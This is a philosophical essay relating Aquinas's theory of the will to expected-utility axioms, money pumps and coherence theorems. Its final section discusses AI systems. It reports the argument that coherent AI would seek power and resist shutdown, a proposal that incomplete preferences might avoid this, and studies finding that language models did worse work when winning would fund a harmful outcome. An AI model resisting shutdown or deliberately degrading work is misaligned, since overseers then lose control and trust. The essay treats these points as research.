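Even when Clare's preferences violate continuity, she can compare any two options, as the completeness axiom requires. Aquinas never discusses such a requirement, but he does discuss free choice, and some modern philosophers in his tradition argue that nobody could choose freely between two options if one simply offered the greater good.

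### What the will cannot refuse

In *The manner in which the will is moved*, on New Advent, Aquinas separates whether a person wills anything from what she wills. Nothing forces her to will at all, because she can always stop thinking about a thing, even happiness. But if she does think about happiness and wills something, she cannot will the opposite, because happiness is the complete good and has no defect. Every other good lacks something, so she can reject it by thinking about its defects. Anna, for example, could turn down a day at the sea by thinking about the traffic. Aquinas compares such a good to an object colored only in part, which the eye can miss by looking at the uncolored part.

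Aquinas says that people must will a few lesser goods as well as happiness. They must will to exist and to live, because they cannot attain their end otherwise. They need not will anything that is unnecessary for that end.

In *Choice, which is an act of the will* (New Advent), Aquinas defines choice as taking one thing in preference to another. He limits it to means, so nobody chooses the ultimate end. He also holds that animals do not choose. A sheep eats one kind of grass and leaves another only because nature has fixed its appetite on the first.

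A person can rank an option first and still be free to refuse it. Anna can stay home on Saturday and still think going to the sea would have been better. The completeness axiom concerns how she ranks her options, not what she is able to do, so Aquinas's account of freedom does not by itself conflict with it.

### The hungry man

One objection in the same question comes closer to the axiom. It says that a hungry man standing between two equally appetizing portions of food, at the same distance from him, will not move toward either, and that Plato explained in the same way why the earth stays still in the middle of the world. If the man cannot choose something equally good, he certainly cannot choose something that looks worse. The objection concludes that he must always take whatever looks best, and so he is not free.

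Aquinas replies that when two things are equal in one respect, the man can still consider a respect in which one is better, and his will then inclines toward it. If both portions smell equally good, he may notice that one is warmer. The reply also suggests how someone could choose the option that first looked worse, since it may be better in a respect he had not yet considered.

Aquinas does not say what happens if the portions are alike in every respect. In decision theory, the man is then indifferent and may take either. The man in Aquinas's reply, however, arrives at a preference by attending to some features of the food, and he might have arrived at the opposite preference by attending to others. He may have had no ranking of the portions until he thought about them.

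### If one option offered everything

In *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987) connect freedom more closely with the lack of a ranking among goods. They list seven kinds of basic good, including life, knowledge, friendship and religion, each of which is a reason to act that needs no further reason. They hold that nobody can meaningfully call one of these goods, as such, better than another. If people could measure them all by some more fundamental good, that good would be the real reason for acting, and the seven would not be basic.

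They make a separate claim about particular options. Someone with only one set of reasons for taking a vacation may still have to choose between the beach and the mountains, since each has some appeal that the other lacks.

These claims are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* quotes David Wiggins's suggestion that two values are incommensurable if "there is no general way" in which they trade off. This might be true of knowledge and friendship even if a person could rank any particular evening of reading against any particular evening with friends, which is the kind of ranking the completeness axiom requires.

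The argument from free choice is clearest in Boyle, Grisez and Finnis (1990), *Incoherence and Consequentialism (or Proportionalism)*:

1. A person who chooses between two options for reasons must see some good in each that the other does not offer.
2. If one option were better without qualification, it would include all the good of the other and more.
3. She would then have every reason to take the better option that she had to take the other, and additional reasons as well.
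4. She would have no reason left to take the other, so she would have no choice to make.

A person offered either £50 or £20 with no strings attached has nothing to deliberate about. Boyle and colleagues accept that people can eliminate some options in this way before they choose. They object to consequentialism, the view that people should judge actions by how much good results from them. If a consequentialist could identify the greater good, they argue, she would not need a moral rule telling her to choose it, because she would have no reason to choose anything else.

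They also think that free choice is incompatible with the single natural end of human life that they attribute to Aristotle. Aquinas argues nearly the opposite, that the will is free about particular goods because it is fixed on a complete good and none of the others is complete. An end limits choice only when there is just one way to reach it, as when people must stay alive to attain anything.

### Ranking higher without including everything

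The argument depends on step 2, which Boyle and colleagues say follows from "the very logic of commensuration". Step 2 is true of sums of money, since £50 contains £20, but not of a utility function. Anna's utility is 1 for the sea and 0.6 for the museum, but there are no paintings at the sea. She still has a reason to go to the museum, even though she ranks it lower, because choosing the sea means giving up something she wanted. The argument therefore shows that in a free choice each option lacks some good that the other has, but it does not show that neither ranks higher.

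Its defenders could answer that, without a common measure, nothing would make Anna's ranking correct. But this answer relies on the claim that the basic goods are irreducible, rather than on free choice. Anna may also have a definite preference even if nothing makes it correct.

Robert Koons, a philosopher sympathetic to Aquinas, writes in *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence* that decision theory supports the idea that numbers can represent a person's choices, but not that they make those choices rational. If Anna's numbers only describe her preferences, they cannot have forced her to go to the sea.

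Grisez accepts that choices can produce rankings. In *Christian Moral Principles*, he agrees that people who go to war for freedom rank liberty ahead of life, but says that "the commensuration is in the choice". On this view, someone who has not yet chosen may have no ranking to consult. Her past choices reveal an order only among options like those she has already faced, and she may change that order. Koons objects that a priority she can cancel at will gives her no reason to keep to it.

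Another objection to the argument is that people sometimes choose what they rank lower. Robert McKim and Peter Simpson imagine Jane, a utilitarian who judges that giving her money to the poor would do more good, but buys a second house instead. Boyle and colleagues reply that feelings can lead Jane to act against reason, but that she is then not choosing the house for a reason. If she does have a reason, such as vacations that would bring her family closer together, the house offers a benefit that the gift does not, so the gift is not better without qualification.

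They are right that the gift does not include the family vacations. But Jane may value those vacations, still think that saving lives matters more, and buy the house anyway. Many people describe choices they regret this way. If a preference is a judgment about which option is better, Jane has a ranking and acts against it.

Koons suggests that Jane's freedom may lie in how she thinks about her options. She dwelt on the house, but she could have dwelt on the famine, and then the gift would have seemed better to her. This fits Aquinas's reply about the hungry man and his remark that the will can accept a thing from one point of view and set it aside from another. *The indetermination of reason and the role of the will* likewise interprets freedom in Aquinas as intellect and will working together, rather than as a third power. A person could be free in this sense even if all her options had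 a correct ranking.

### Does the ultimate end rank the options?

Koons also thinks that many goods are objectively ranked. He argues that saving a young person's life is plainly better than some trivial amusement. He also appeals to a hierarchy of being, in which sharing in God's life is higher than natural life, and the life of the intellect is higher than that of the senses. The vision of God corresponds to sharing in God's life, scientific knowledge to the life of the intellect, and perception to the life of the senses. Koons concludes that the vision of God is better than scientific knowledge, which is better than perception.

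He compares goods on the same level by how fully a person achieves them. Other things being equal, excellence in painting is better than mediocrity in singing. A life with some excellence is therefore better than one of deliberate mediocrity, even if the mediocre life contains a few things that the other lacks.

Grisez and his colleagues can accept some of these verdicts for other reasons. They could say that letting someone die for the sake of a game is unfair to that person, without calling life a higher good than play. They also hold that reason sets priorities for everyone, such as following one's conscience, but does not rank the basic goods.

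Koons accepts that some pairs of options have no ranking. He rejects only the claim that different kinds of good can never be compared by their own worth. Excellence in painting and excellence in music may be too unlike to compare, and slight friendships and slight pleasures in art may be too indefinite. So Koons and the philosophers he criticizes agree that the ranking of goods has gaps, but disagree about how common they are.

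The gaps may be wider for lotteries than for outcomes that are certain, as the two sisters' disagreement about the hospital suggests. Koons adds that almost any choice involves some risk, because a person who stops deliberating is betting that further thought would not change her mind.

### The small-improvement test

A gap in someone's preferences is easy to mistake for indifference, because in both cases she prefers neither option. Philosophers distinguish the two by asking whether she would prefer one option if it were slightly better.

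Lucy has to choose between teaching at a primary school and nursing at a hospital. She has thought about it for months and prefers neither. The hospital then offers her free parking, which she would like, but she still has no preference. If she had been indifferent between the jobs, the parking would have settled her choice, just as a penny off one of two identical tins of soup would settle which to buy.

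Let S be the school, H the hospital, and H⁺ the hospital with parking. If Lucy were indifferent between S and H, then

S ∼ H and H⁺ ≻ H would together imply H⁺ ≻ S,

by transitivity. She prefers H⁺ to H but not to S, so she was not indifferent between S and H. If she does not prefer S to H⁺ either, and is not indifferent between them, her preferences are incomplete.

A defender of completeness could say that Lucy has a preference but has not yet discovered it, and that the parking is too small to outweigh a difference she cannot see. The test cannot rule this out, since a person who is unsure of her ranking may behave like a person who has none. But after months of reflection, Lucy has all the facts she can get about both jobs. The assumption that a hidden ranking must exist needs support beyond the axiom itself.

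Aquinas's hungry man might fail to notice that he was indifferent, because he could always find some small advantage in one portion. Lucy can find advantages in both jobs, but they don't settle which one to take. She can still choose, as Aquinas says the hungry man can, by letting one of those advantages count for her, and she need not conclude that the other job would have been worse.

### More than one utility function

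No single utility function fits Lucy's preferences, because it would assign numbers to S and H, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. A set of functions can fit them better. One lottery is at least as good as another for her if its expected utility is at least as high on *every* function in the set, and she prefers it if its expected utility is also higher on at least one. If the first lottery has higher expected utility on one function and the second has higher expected utility on another, she doesn't rank them.

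Suppose Lucy would like best of all to teach nursing, which would combine both vocations, and would like least to do neither. Two functions might then represent her preferences:

| Outcome | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching nursing | 1 | 1 |
| School | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Hospital with parking | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Hospital | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The hospital job with parking scores higher than the one without on both functions, so Lucy prefers it. The school job scores higher than both hospital jobs on u₁ and lower than both on u₂, so the parking makes no difference to her choice between the school and the hospital.

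We can now offer Lucy the standard gamble. She can choose either the school for certain or a lottery that gives her a post teaching nursing with probability p and neither vocation otherwise. The lottery has an expected utility of p under both utility functions.

- If p is 0.5 or less, she prefers the school.
- If p is 0.8 or more, she prefers the lottery.
- If p is between 0.5 and 0.8, she has no ranking.

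The same gamble gives a range for Lucy, whereas it gave a single number, 0.6, for Anna's museum. Lucy therefore violates continuity as well as completeness, if continuity requires some lottery to be *exactly* as good as the school.

Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a single utility function can respect all of an agent's preferences even when they are incomplete. However, a higher number then does not always indicate a preference. For example, the average of Lucy's two functions gives the school 0.65, the hospital 0.65, and the hospital with parking 0.66. This average never contradicts her preferences, but it ranks the hospital with parking above the school even though she has no preference between them.

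Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of functions can represent incomplete preferences exactly if the preferences satisfy transitivity, independence, and a different form of continuity. This continuity condition requires, roughly, that if one lottery remains at least as good as another while their probabilities gradually change, it is still at least as good when the probabilities reach their final values.

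The set has at least one surprising consequence. Suppose p is 0.6. Lucy prefers neither the school nor the hospital to the lottery. But a coin toss between the two jobs has an expected utility of 0.65 on both functions, so she prefers the toss to the lottery. Once the coin has landed, she will have a job that she does not prefer to the lottery. One might defend the toss as a hedge, because it does fairly well whatever weight she gives each vocation. But if she has no opinion about those weights, it is not clear why she should want to hedge.

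### One end, many ways of life

A set of functions is more like Aquinas's ultimate end than a single function is, at least if people can pursue that end in several ways of life. Finnis thinks they can. He describes the imperfect happiness of this life as realizing the basic goods in an appropriate way, and adds that there may be many appropriate ways with no common measure. Both of Lucy's functions rank the school and the hospital above doing neither. Her end could likewise give her good reason to take up one of the two vocations without determining which. Grisez and colleagues similarly say that a person may be sure she ought to get an education and still have many acceptable courses to choose from.

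A set of utility functions can still rank some options definitely. If an option would deprive Lucy of something she needs for any good life, every function in the set can rank it lower. Someone who gives charity lexical priority could compare options by charity first, then use a set of functions for the goods below it.

On Aquinas's account, Lucy can turn down teaching nursing even though it comes first on both functions, because it is a particular good and she can find something lacking in it. Her freedom therefore does not come from the gaps in her ranking.

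The functions also don't show why she wants either job. Lucy might see teaching and nursing as two ways of serving God, her one ultimate end. If the politician who lives for both power and pleasure had no settled view on how to trade one against the other, his preferences could fit the same table, with high office in place of the school and an affair in place of the hospital.

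## Whether coherence arguments describe a unified will

Lucy's preferences have gaps, Clare puts charity before everything else, and Maurice takes the gamble in one of Allais's choices and the sure million in the other. Each of them breaks an axiom, and coherence arguments are meant to show that they could lose something by it. The usual argument is the money pump, a series of trades in which an agent, following his own preferences, pays for something he could have kept for free. If only people who satisfy all four axioms are safe from such losses, then everyone has a practical reason to have a utility function. Even then, having one might not give a person the unity that Aquinas finds in the will.

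### Paying to end where one began

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) includes a story set in 1955. A university has offered a man a full professorship at $5,000 (A). He could instead be an associate professor at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C because each better title means only slightly less pay, but he prefers C to A because C pays much more. The dean offers him three swaps at $20 each.

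| Offer | He gives up | He gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $60 |

He ends up with the full professorship he started with and $60 less, and the dean can begin again.

The professor can avoid this if he knows that exactly three offers are coming. He would accept the third, so accepting the second means ending up back at A, having paid $60 in total. He would rather stop at C, having paid $20, so he accepts the first offer and refuses the second. He ends up with a job he prefers to the one he had.

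Gustafsson repairs the argument by having the dean ask for money at the start. The professor has A and knows that the dean will make these offers in order until he accepts one:

1. He pays $20 and keeps A.
2. He swaps A for B at no cost.
3. He swaps A for C at no cost.

He would accept the third offer, because he prefers C to A. So at the second offer he would be choosing between B and C, and he would take B. At the first offer he is therefore choosing between B and A less $20, and he pays the $20. Yet he could have kept A without paying anything by refusing all three offers. If small sums make no difference to his preferences, a longer series of offers can cost him more than a million dollars.

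Each of the professor's choices makes sense given his preferences, so Gustafsson concludes that the preferences are irrational. Aquinas could also object to them. He holds that without an ultimate end no intention would ever come to rest, and the professor cannot rest content with any contract because he always prefers another. But the professor's purposes don't form a cycle as his preferences do. He wants all three jobs for pay and standing, and has never settled how much pay a better title is worth. Once he settled that, the dean could no longer exploit him, even if he had no idea what he wanted pay and standing for.

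### What the pumps establish for each axiom

Completeness is harder to defend in this way. Suppose Lucy has the hospital job with parking. Someone offers to swap it for the school job, and then to swap the school job for the hospital job without parking. She has no preference in either case, so she may accept both swaps and lose her parking for nothing. But she may also refuse, so she isn't certain to lose it.

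To force a loss, Gustafsson adds a rule of caution. The rule forbids passing up an option if doing so might leave you with a slightly worse version of it and cannot leave you with anything you prefer to it. Lucy now gets up to four offers, one at a time, until she accepts one. We assume that sums as small as £20 don't remove the gap in her preferences between the two jobs.

1. She pays £10 and keeps the hospital job with parking.
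2. She pays £20 and keeps the hospital job with parking.
3. She takes the school job at no cost.
4. She pays £10 and takes the school job.

If Lucy reached the fourth offer, she might either accept it or keep the hospital job. The rule therefore requires her to accept the third offer, while the school job is still free. At the second offer, she would be choosing between the school job and the hospital job less £20, and might take either. So the rule requires her to pay £10 at the first offer, because she might otherwise pay £20 later. She could have kept her job and her parking without paying anything by refusing all four offers.

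But Lucy can refuse all four without acting against any of her preferences, so it is unclear why she should pay. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, suggests a policy that protects her in every case of this kind, which is never to choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. If Lucy refuses to pay £10 for the hospital job, she will not pay £20 for it, and if she refuses the free school job, she will not pay £10 for it. She ends up with one job or the other and pays nothing.

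Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. Suppose Lucy has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y if she prefers X to Y. This would conflict with her preferences if she also preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, she would prefer X to both Y and Z, and since she could foresee the choice, she would not have turned down X.

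Gustafsson discusses a similar approach, in which a person keeps to a plan unless she prefers to depart from it. He objects that when Lucy reaches the fourth offer, the free school job is gone, and paying £10 for the school job is no worse, by her own ranking, than keeping the hospital job. He may be right that paying would not be irrational, but refusing would not be irrational either, and refusing is enough to save her from the pump.

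The argument for independence is stronger. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. This violates independence because the second choice is the first with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both options.

Suppose this man has a ticket for a prize draw. He has a two-in-three chance of winning, and the prize is an even chance of $3 million. Before the draw, a dealer offers to leave him alone for $100. If he refuses and then wins the draw, the dealer will offer him $1 million for certain in place of the prize, and he knows he will accept. Refusing to pay would therefore turn his one-in-three chance of $3 million into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which he likes less. So he pays $100 to keep the dealer away, although he could have kept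 his ticket for free by refusing both offers. Gustafsson constructs a similar money pump for people who choose as Maurice does.

The man could escape by deciding in advance to refuse the million and keeping to that decision. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson argues against several versions of it. If the man still prefers the million when the offer comes, he would be acting against his own preference by refusing it. If he has to change his preferences to avoid the loss, that suggests the original ones were irrational. He might care about keeping to his plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks that merely having made a plan gives him no reason to follow it. This last point is less convincing than the others, because many people want to be able to rely on their own decisions, and it is not obviously irrational to give up some money for that.

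For continuity, Gustafsson offers only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument". Suppose someone could put Clare's charity at risk and then sell her protection. If she gives charity lexical priority, she would pay £20 to remove even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it. The seller would gain £20 for removing a risk that would almost certainly have done her no harm. Gustafsson thinks this also counts against her preferences, but he allows that the principle behind this argument may be less plausible than the one behind ordinary money pumps.

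Unlike the professor, who pays $20 and gets nothing for it, Clare gets protection that she wants. Her willingness to pay is another case of Huemer's problem of tiny risks. It may show that her priorities are extreme, but it does not show that they are inconsistent. In Aquinas's theology, nobody could sell her this protection anyway, because a person loses charity only by his own mortal sin, so the most anyone could sell her is help in avoiding temptation.

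Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, for continuity, and for the version of independence that the theorem needs all assume completeness. If Lucy's gaps are acceptable, these arguments are in doubt too. His arguments against the professor and the man with the ticket do not assume completeness, so the strongest coherence arguments rule out circular preferences and reversals like the ticket holder's, but they do not establish all four axioms.

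### Whether there are coherence theorems

Writers on artificial intelligence have often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must act as if maximizing expected utility or else be liable to follow dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems these writers cite and concluded that none of them proves this.

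The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms with a utility function, but it is not about losses. Savage's theorem is similar, except that it also derives the agent's probabilities from her preferences. The Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses from bets that an agent accepts because her degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but they restrict only her beliefs, not her preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the avoidance of "vulnerabilities" but overlooked completeness.

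A critic replied with a short theorem. Suppose an agent can always state how much it would pay to move from one possible world to another, and no series of moves returns it to its starting point at a net cost. Then its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that an agent without circular preferences may still lack a utility function. The critic agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but he thought the definition odd because anyone who describes a theorem in ordinary English leaves out some of its assumptions.

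Another commenter on Thornley's post objected that, by the same reasoning, there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since people can reject their assumptions too. Thornley answered that he had taken his definition from the writers he was criticizing. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general.

These replies are mostly about what to call a theorem. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) gave a more substantial reply in *Why Not Subagents?*, where they ask whether an agent with gaps in its preferences would choose to keep them. Wentworth had earlier compared such an agent to a committee whose members each have a utility function, and which makes a trade only if no member objects. Suppose the committee has a mushroom pizza, and all its members prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about anchovy. Someone offers to swap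 the mushroom pizza for an anchovy one, and a member vetoes the trade. Had the committee accepted, it could then have swapped the anchovy pizza for a pepperoni one. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the members would do better to agree in advance to accept some trades of this kind, and that such agreements tend to complete the committee's preferences.

Thornley answered that if a committee foresees both trades, it can make them without completing its preferences. Wentworth replied that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley then extended his rule to such cases. If the committee thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone will offer pepperoni for anchovy, it can treat accepting the anchovy as a lottery and ask whether it prefers that lottery to mushroom.

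*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley with proofs about an agent that considers whole plans and never follows one it likes less than another available plan. Such an agent avoids dominated plans even when it is uncertain what will happen, and its preferences can stay incomplete. In the article's example, a hungry and thirsty mule cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that does not mean it preferred the hay.

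### Consistency among choices and order among ends

In these arguments, coherence means that an agent's choices or preferences are consistent with one another, whatever they are about. For Aquinas, unity is an order among ends in which a person wants everything else for the sake of one end. Four people illustrate how much the two can differ.

| Person | Do his or her preferences fit a vNM utility function? | Are all his or her ends subordinate to one? |
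|---|---|---|
| The miser | Yes | Yes, to having money |
| The politician | Yes | No |
| The saint | No, because continuity fails | Yes, to God |
| The weak-willed man | Not if we take his choices over a whole day | Not in everything he does |

The miser would be hard to exploit with a money pump, since he watches every coin. He gives up sleep, friends and good food when they cost him money, and keeps them when they help him earn it. His will is both coherent and ordered to a single end. Aquinas thinks he has chosen the wrong end, but that criticism depends on Aquinas's account of beatitude and doesn't follow just from the fact that the miser lives for one thing.

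Grisez gives the example of a politician who lives for high office and sexual pleasure. Suppose he will risk his office for an affair if the chance of losing both is below 2 percent, but not if it is higher. We can then assign a utility of 1 to having both, 0.98 to office alone, and 0 to neither. If he always chooses according to these utilities, nobody can exploit him with a money pump.

His two ends are like two members of Wentworth's committee who have signed a contract. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* points out that a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi applies to such committees. Suppose the members and the committee all have vNM utility functions, and the committee is indifferent whenever all its members are. The committee's function must then be a weighted sum of theirs. If power counts as 1 when the politician has office and 0 when he does not, and pleasure counts as 1 or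 0 in the same way, his function is

u = 0.98 × power + 0.02 × pleasure.

Suppose a man wants two goods, but does not want either for the sake of the other, or both for the sake of something else. His utility function can still assign them weights, which record how much of one he will give up for the other.

A doctor might also trade hours of sleep for hours of study at a fixed rate. But she wants both in order to treat her patients well, so she can explain the rate by what her patients need, and would change it if their needs changed. If someone offers her a year abroad, she can ask what it would do for her patients, just as the politician can ask what it would do for his power and pleasure. If he finds that he also wants to see the world for its own sake, he has to add another term to the sum, with a weight that he can't work out from either of his present ends.

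Aquinas would deny that anyone could be quite like this politician. If Grisez is right that such people exist, then a person's choices can be perfectly consistent even when their will lacks the unity Aquinas describes.

The saint, like the woman who gives her friendship with God lexical priority over her health, satisfies every axiom except continuity. The saint's will is the most unified of the four, if we judge by how firmly it subordinates everything else to one good. Anyone who identifies having a unified will with satisfying the four axioms therefore has to say that the politician's will is unified and the saint's is not. It would be more reasonable to drop continuity, which has the weakest money-pump argument, from the definition of coherence, so that the saint's preferences count as coherent.

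Owen is weak-willed and wants to stop smoking. Every morning he pays a neighbor £5 to take his cigarettes away, and every evening he pays £5 to get them back. After a week he has spent £70 and still has his cigarettes. Although he loses money as he would in a money pump, he might satisfy all four axioms in the morning and again in the evening, with a different utility function each time. The axioms apply to preferences at one time, and Gustafsson assumes that an agent's preferences stay the same throughout the trades in a money pump. Owen might also judge in the evening that he would do better not to smoke, and smoke anyway. In that case, if preferences are judgments about what is better, his preferences are consistent all day, but he fails to act on them in the evening.

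Owen's actions can also depart from his ends. Suppose he wants to be healthy so that he can serve God and look after his children, but he smokes in the evening for pleasure, which serves neither purpose. On Aquinas's account, he can remain habitually ordered to God if this is a minor fault, but that commitment does not explain why he smokes. So Owen can have a consistent ranking and a settled ultimate end, and still act in a way that fits neither.

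Aquinas and the decision theorists would agree that Owen is wasting his £70, and that the professor's $20 is wasted in the same way. For Aquinas, a person should use whatever serves an end to the extent that the end requires, and the £70 does nothing for Owen's health, his children or even his pleasure in smoking. Both accounts rule out spending money to end up where one started, and both expect people to choose means that suit what they want.

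But a person can have either kind of unity without the other. Suppose a parish treasurer wants everything for the sake of God and gives away the parish's money for that reason. She prefers a school to a hospice because the school helps more people, the hospice to an orphanage because the hospice's need is more urgent, and the orphanage to the school because the orphanage has nobody else to support it. A dishonest agent who charged a fee for each change of plan could pump her as easily as the dean pumped the professor. Her end is clear, but she has not worked out how these considerations together bear on it, and a check for circular preferences would show her the mistake. The politician would pass every such check without learning from it what his power and pleasure are for.

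### Coherence in AI systems

Coherence became important to writers on AI through a three-step argument, which Harris sets out in a summary of a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales: advanced AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and we can predict how an expected utility maximizer will behave. Bales argues that all three claims are false. Thornley notes that people who accept the argument often predict that advanced AI will seek power and resist being shut down. He hopes that gaps like Lucy's could be useful, since a system with no preference between being shut down and carrying on might not resist.

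*Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) argues that intelligent systems are unlikely to become utility maximizers. It defines strong coherence informally as having unchangeable final goals, and more formally as choosing whatever maximizes the expected value of one fixed utility function. The article treats these as versions of the same idea, but they differ, because the politician could have one fixed utility function and two final goals. The article says that people and other mammals value things such as play and friendship in ways that depend on the situation, and that systems trained by machine learning will probably be similar.

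One commenter replied that such systems might build a utility maximizer even if they do not turn themselves into one. The article's author answered that nobody knows how to build a capable utility maximizer, even on purpose. The commenter said this could soon change, since one can always put a mind inside a loop that evaluates plans, even if doing so is inefficient. Another commenter described an agent that maximizes how well it obeys a set of moral rules, and a defender of strong coherence accepted this agent as a utility maximizer too. If it counts as one, we learn very little about what an agent's ends are or how they are related from knowing that it is a utility maximizer.

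Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, also measured how consistent language models' preferences are by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitting a utility function to their choices. Under this method, a model should choose the higher-utility outcome more reliably when the two outcomes are further apart in utility. They found that models' preferences are highly coherent, and more so in larger models, and that models value an uncertain outcome at close to the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

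This is good evidence of consistency, though forced choices don't easily reveal a gap in a model's ranking. If the model chose the school half the time and the hospital the other half, we would not know whether it was indifferent or, like Lucy, had no ranking. We would have to add the parking and ask again. The order of the options can also affect the answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that a model indifferent between two options should give each a probability of one half only if it has no bias toward whichever comes first.

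Later tests have given mixed results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that findings about whether models choose like consistent economic agents vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models that judge on behalf of a person whose tastes have been described to them. It concludes that their judgments about items and about priced offers do not fit a single scale in dollars. On such a scale, if a kettle is worth $30 to someone and a toaster $20, then a kettle for $25 and a toaster for $15 are equally good offers. Fitting a dollar scale is a stricter test than ranking outcomes in order, and the judgments concern someone else's preferences, so the result does not directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues.

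These studies test consistency, and even perfect consistency would not show whether a model is more like the miser or the politician. Mazeika and colleagues' method has also revealed preferences that nobody intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. A stable preference like this shows that the model has something like the politician's rate of exchange, but not that it wants anything for the sake of anything else.

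An end should also affect what an agent does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies, and fitted a utility function to its choices. The functions predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices held out of the fitting.

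The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. The researchers told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. This outcome came sometimes from the top third of the model's own ranking and sometimes from the bottom third. Three other models judged the work without being told which outcome was at stake.

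| What the researchers compared | How often the judges preferred the first version, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against calling it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could do better when someone urged them to, so they had not reached their limit. They also did worse when success would fund something harmful, so they were not ignoring what the sponsor would pay for. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent set of choices is not evidence that a model's preferences motivate it in other situations. They also cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models'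 preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

For Aquinas, an ultimate end moves a person to act, and the force of the first intention remains in everything done for the sake of that end. The outcomes these models ranked highest did not move them in that way when they were writing and translating. The models may still have ends. A conscientious translator might care a great deal about which charity a sponsor supports and still translate equally well whichever it is, because she wants to do her work properly. To find out whether a model is like her, researchers would have to investigate what it does its work for, which they cannot learn from a ranking of charities.
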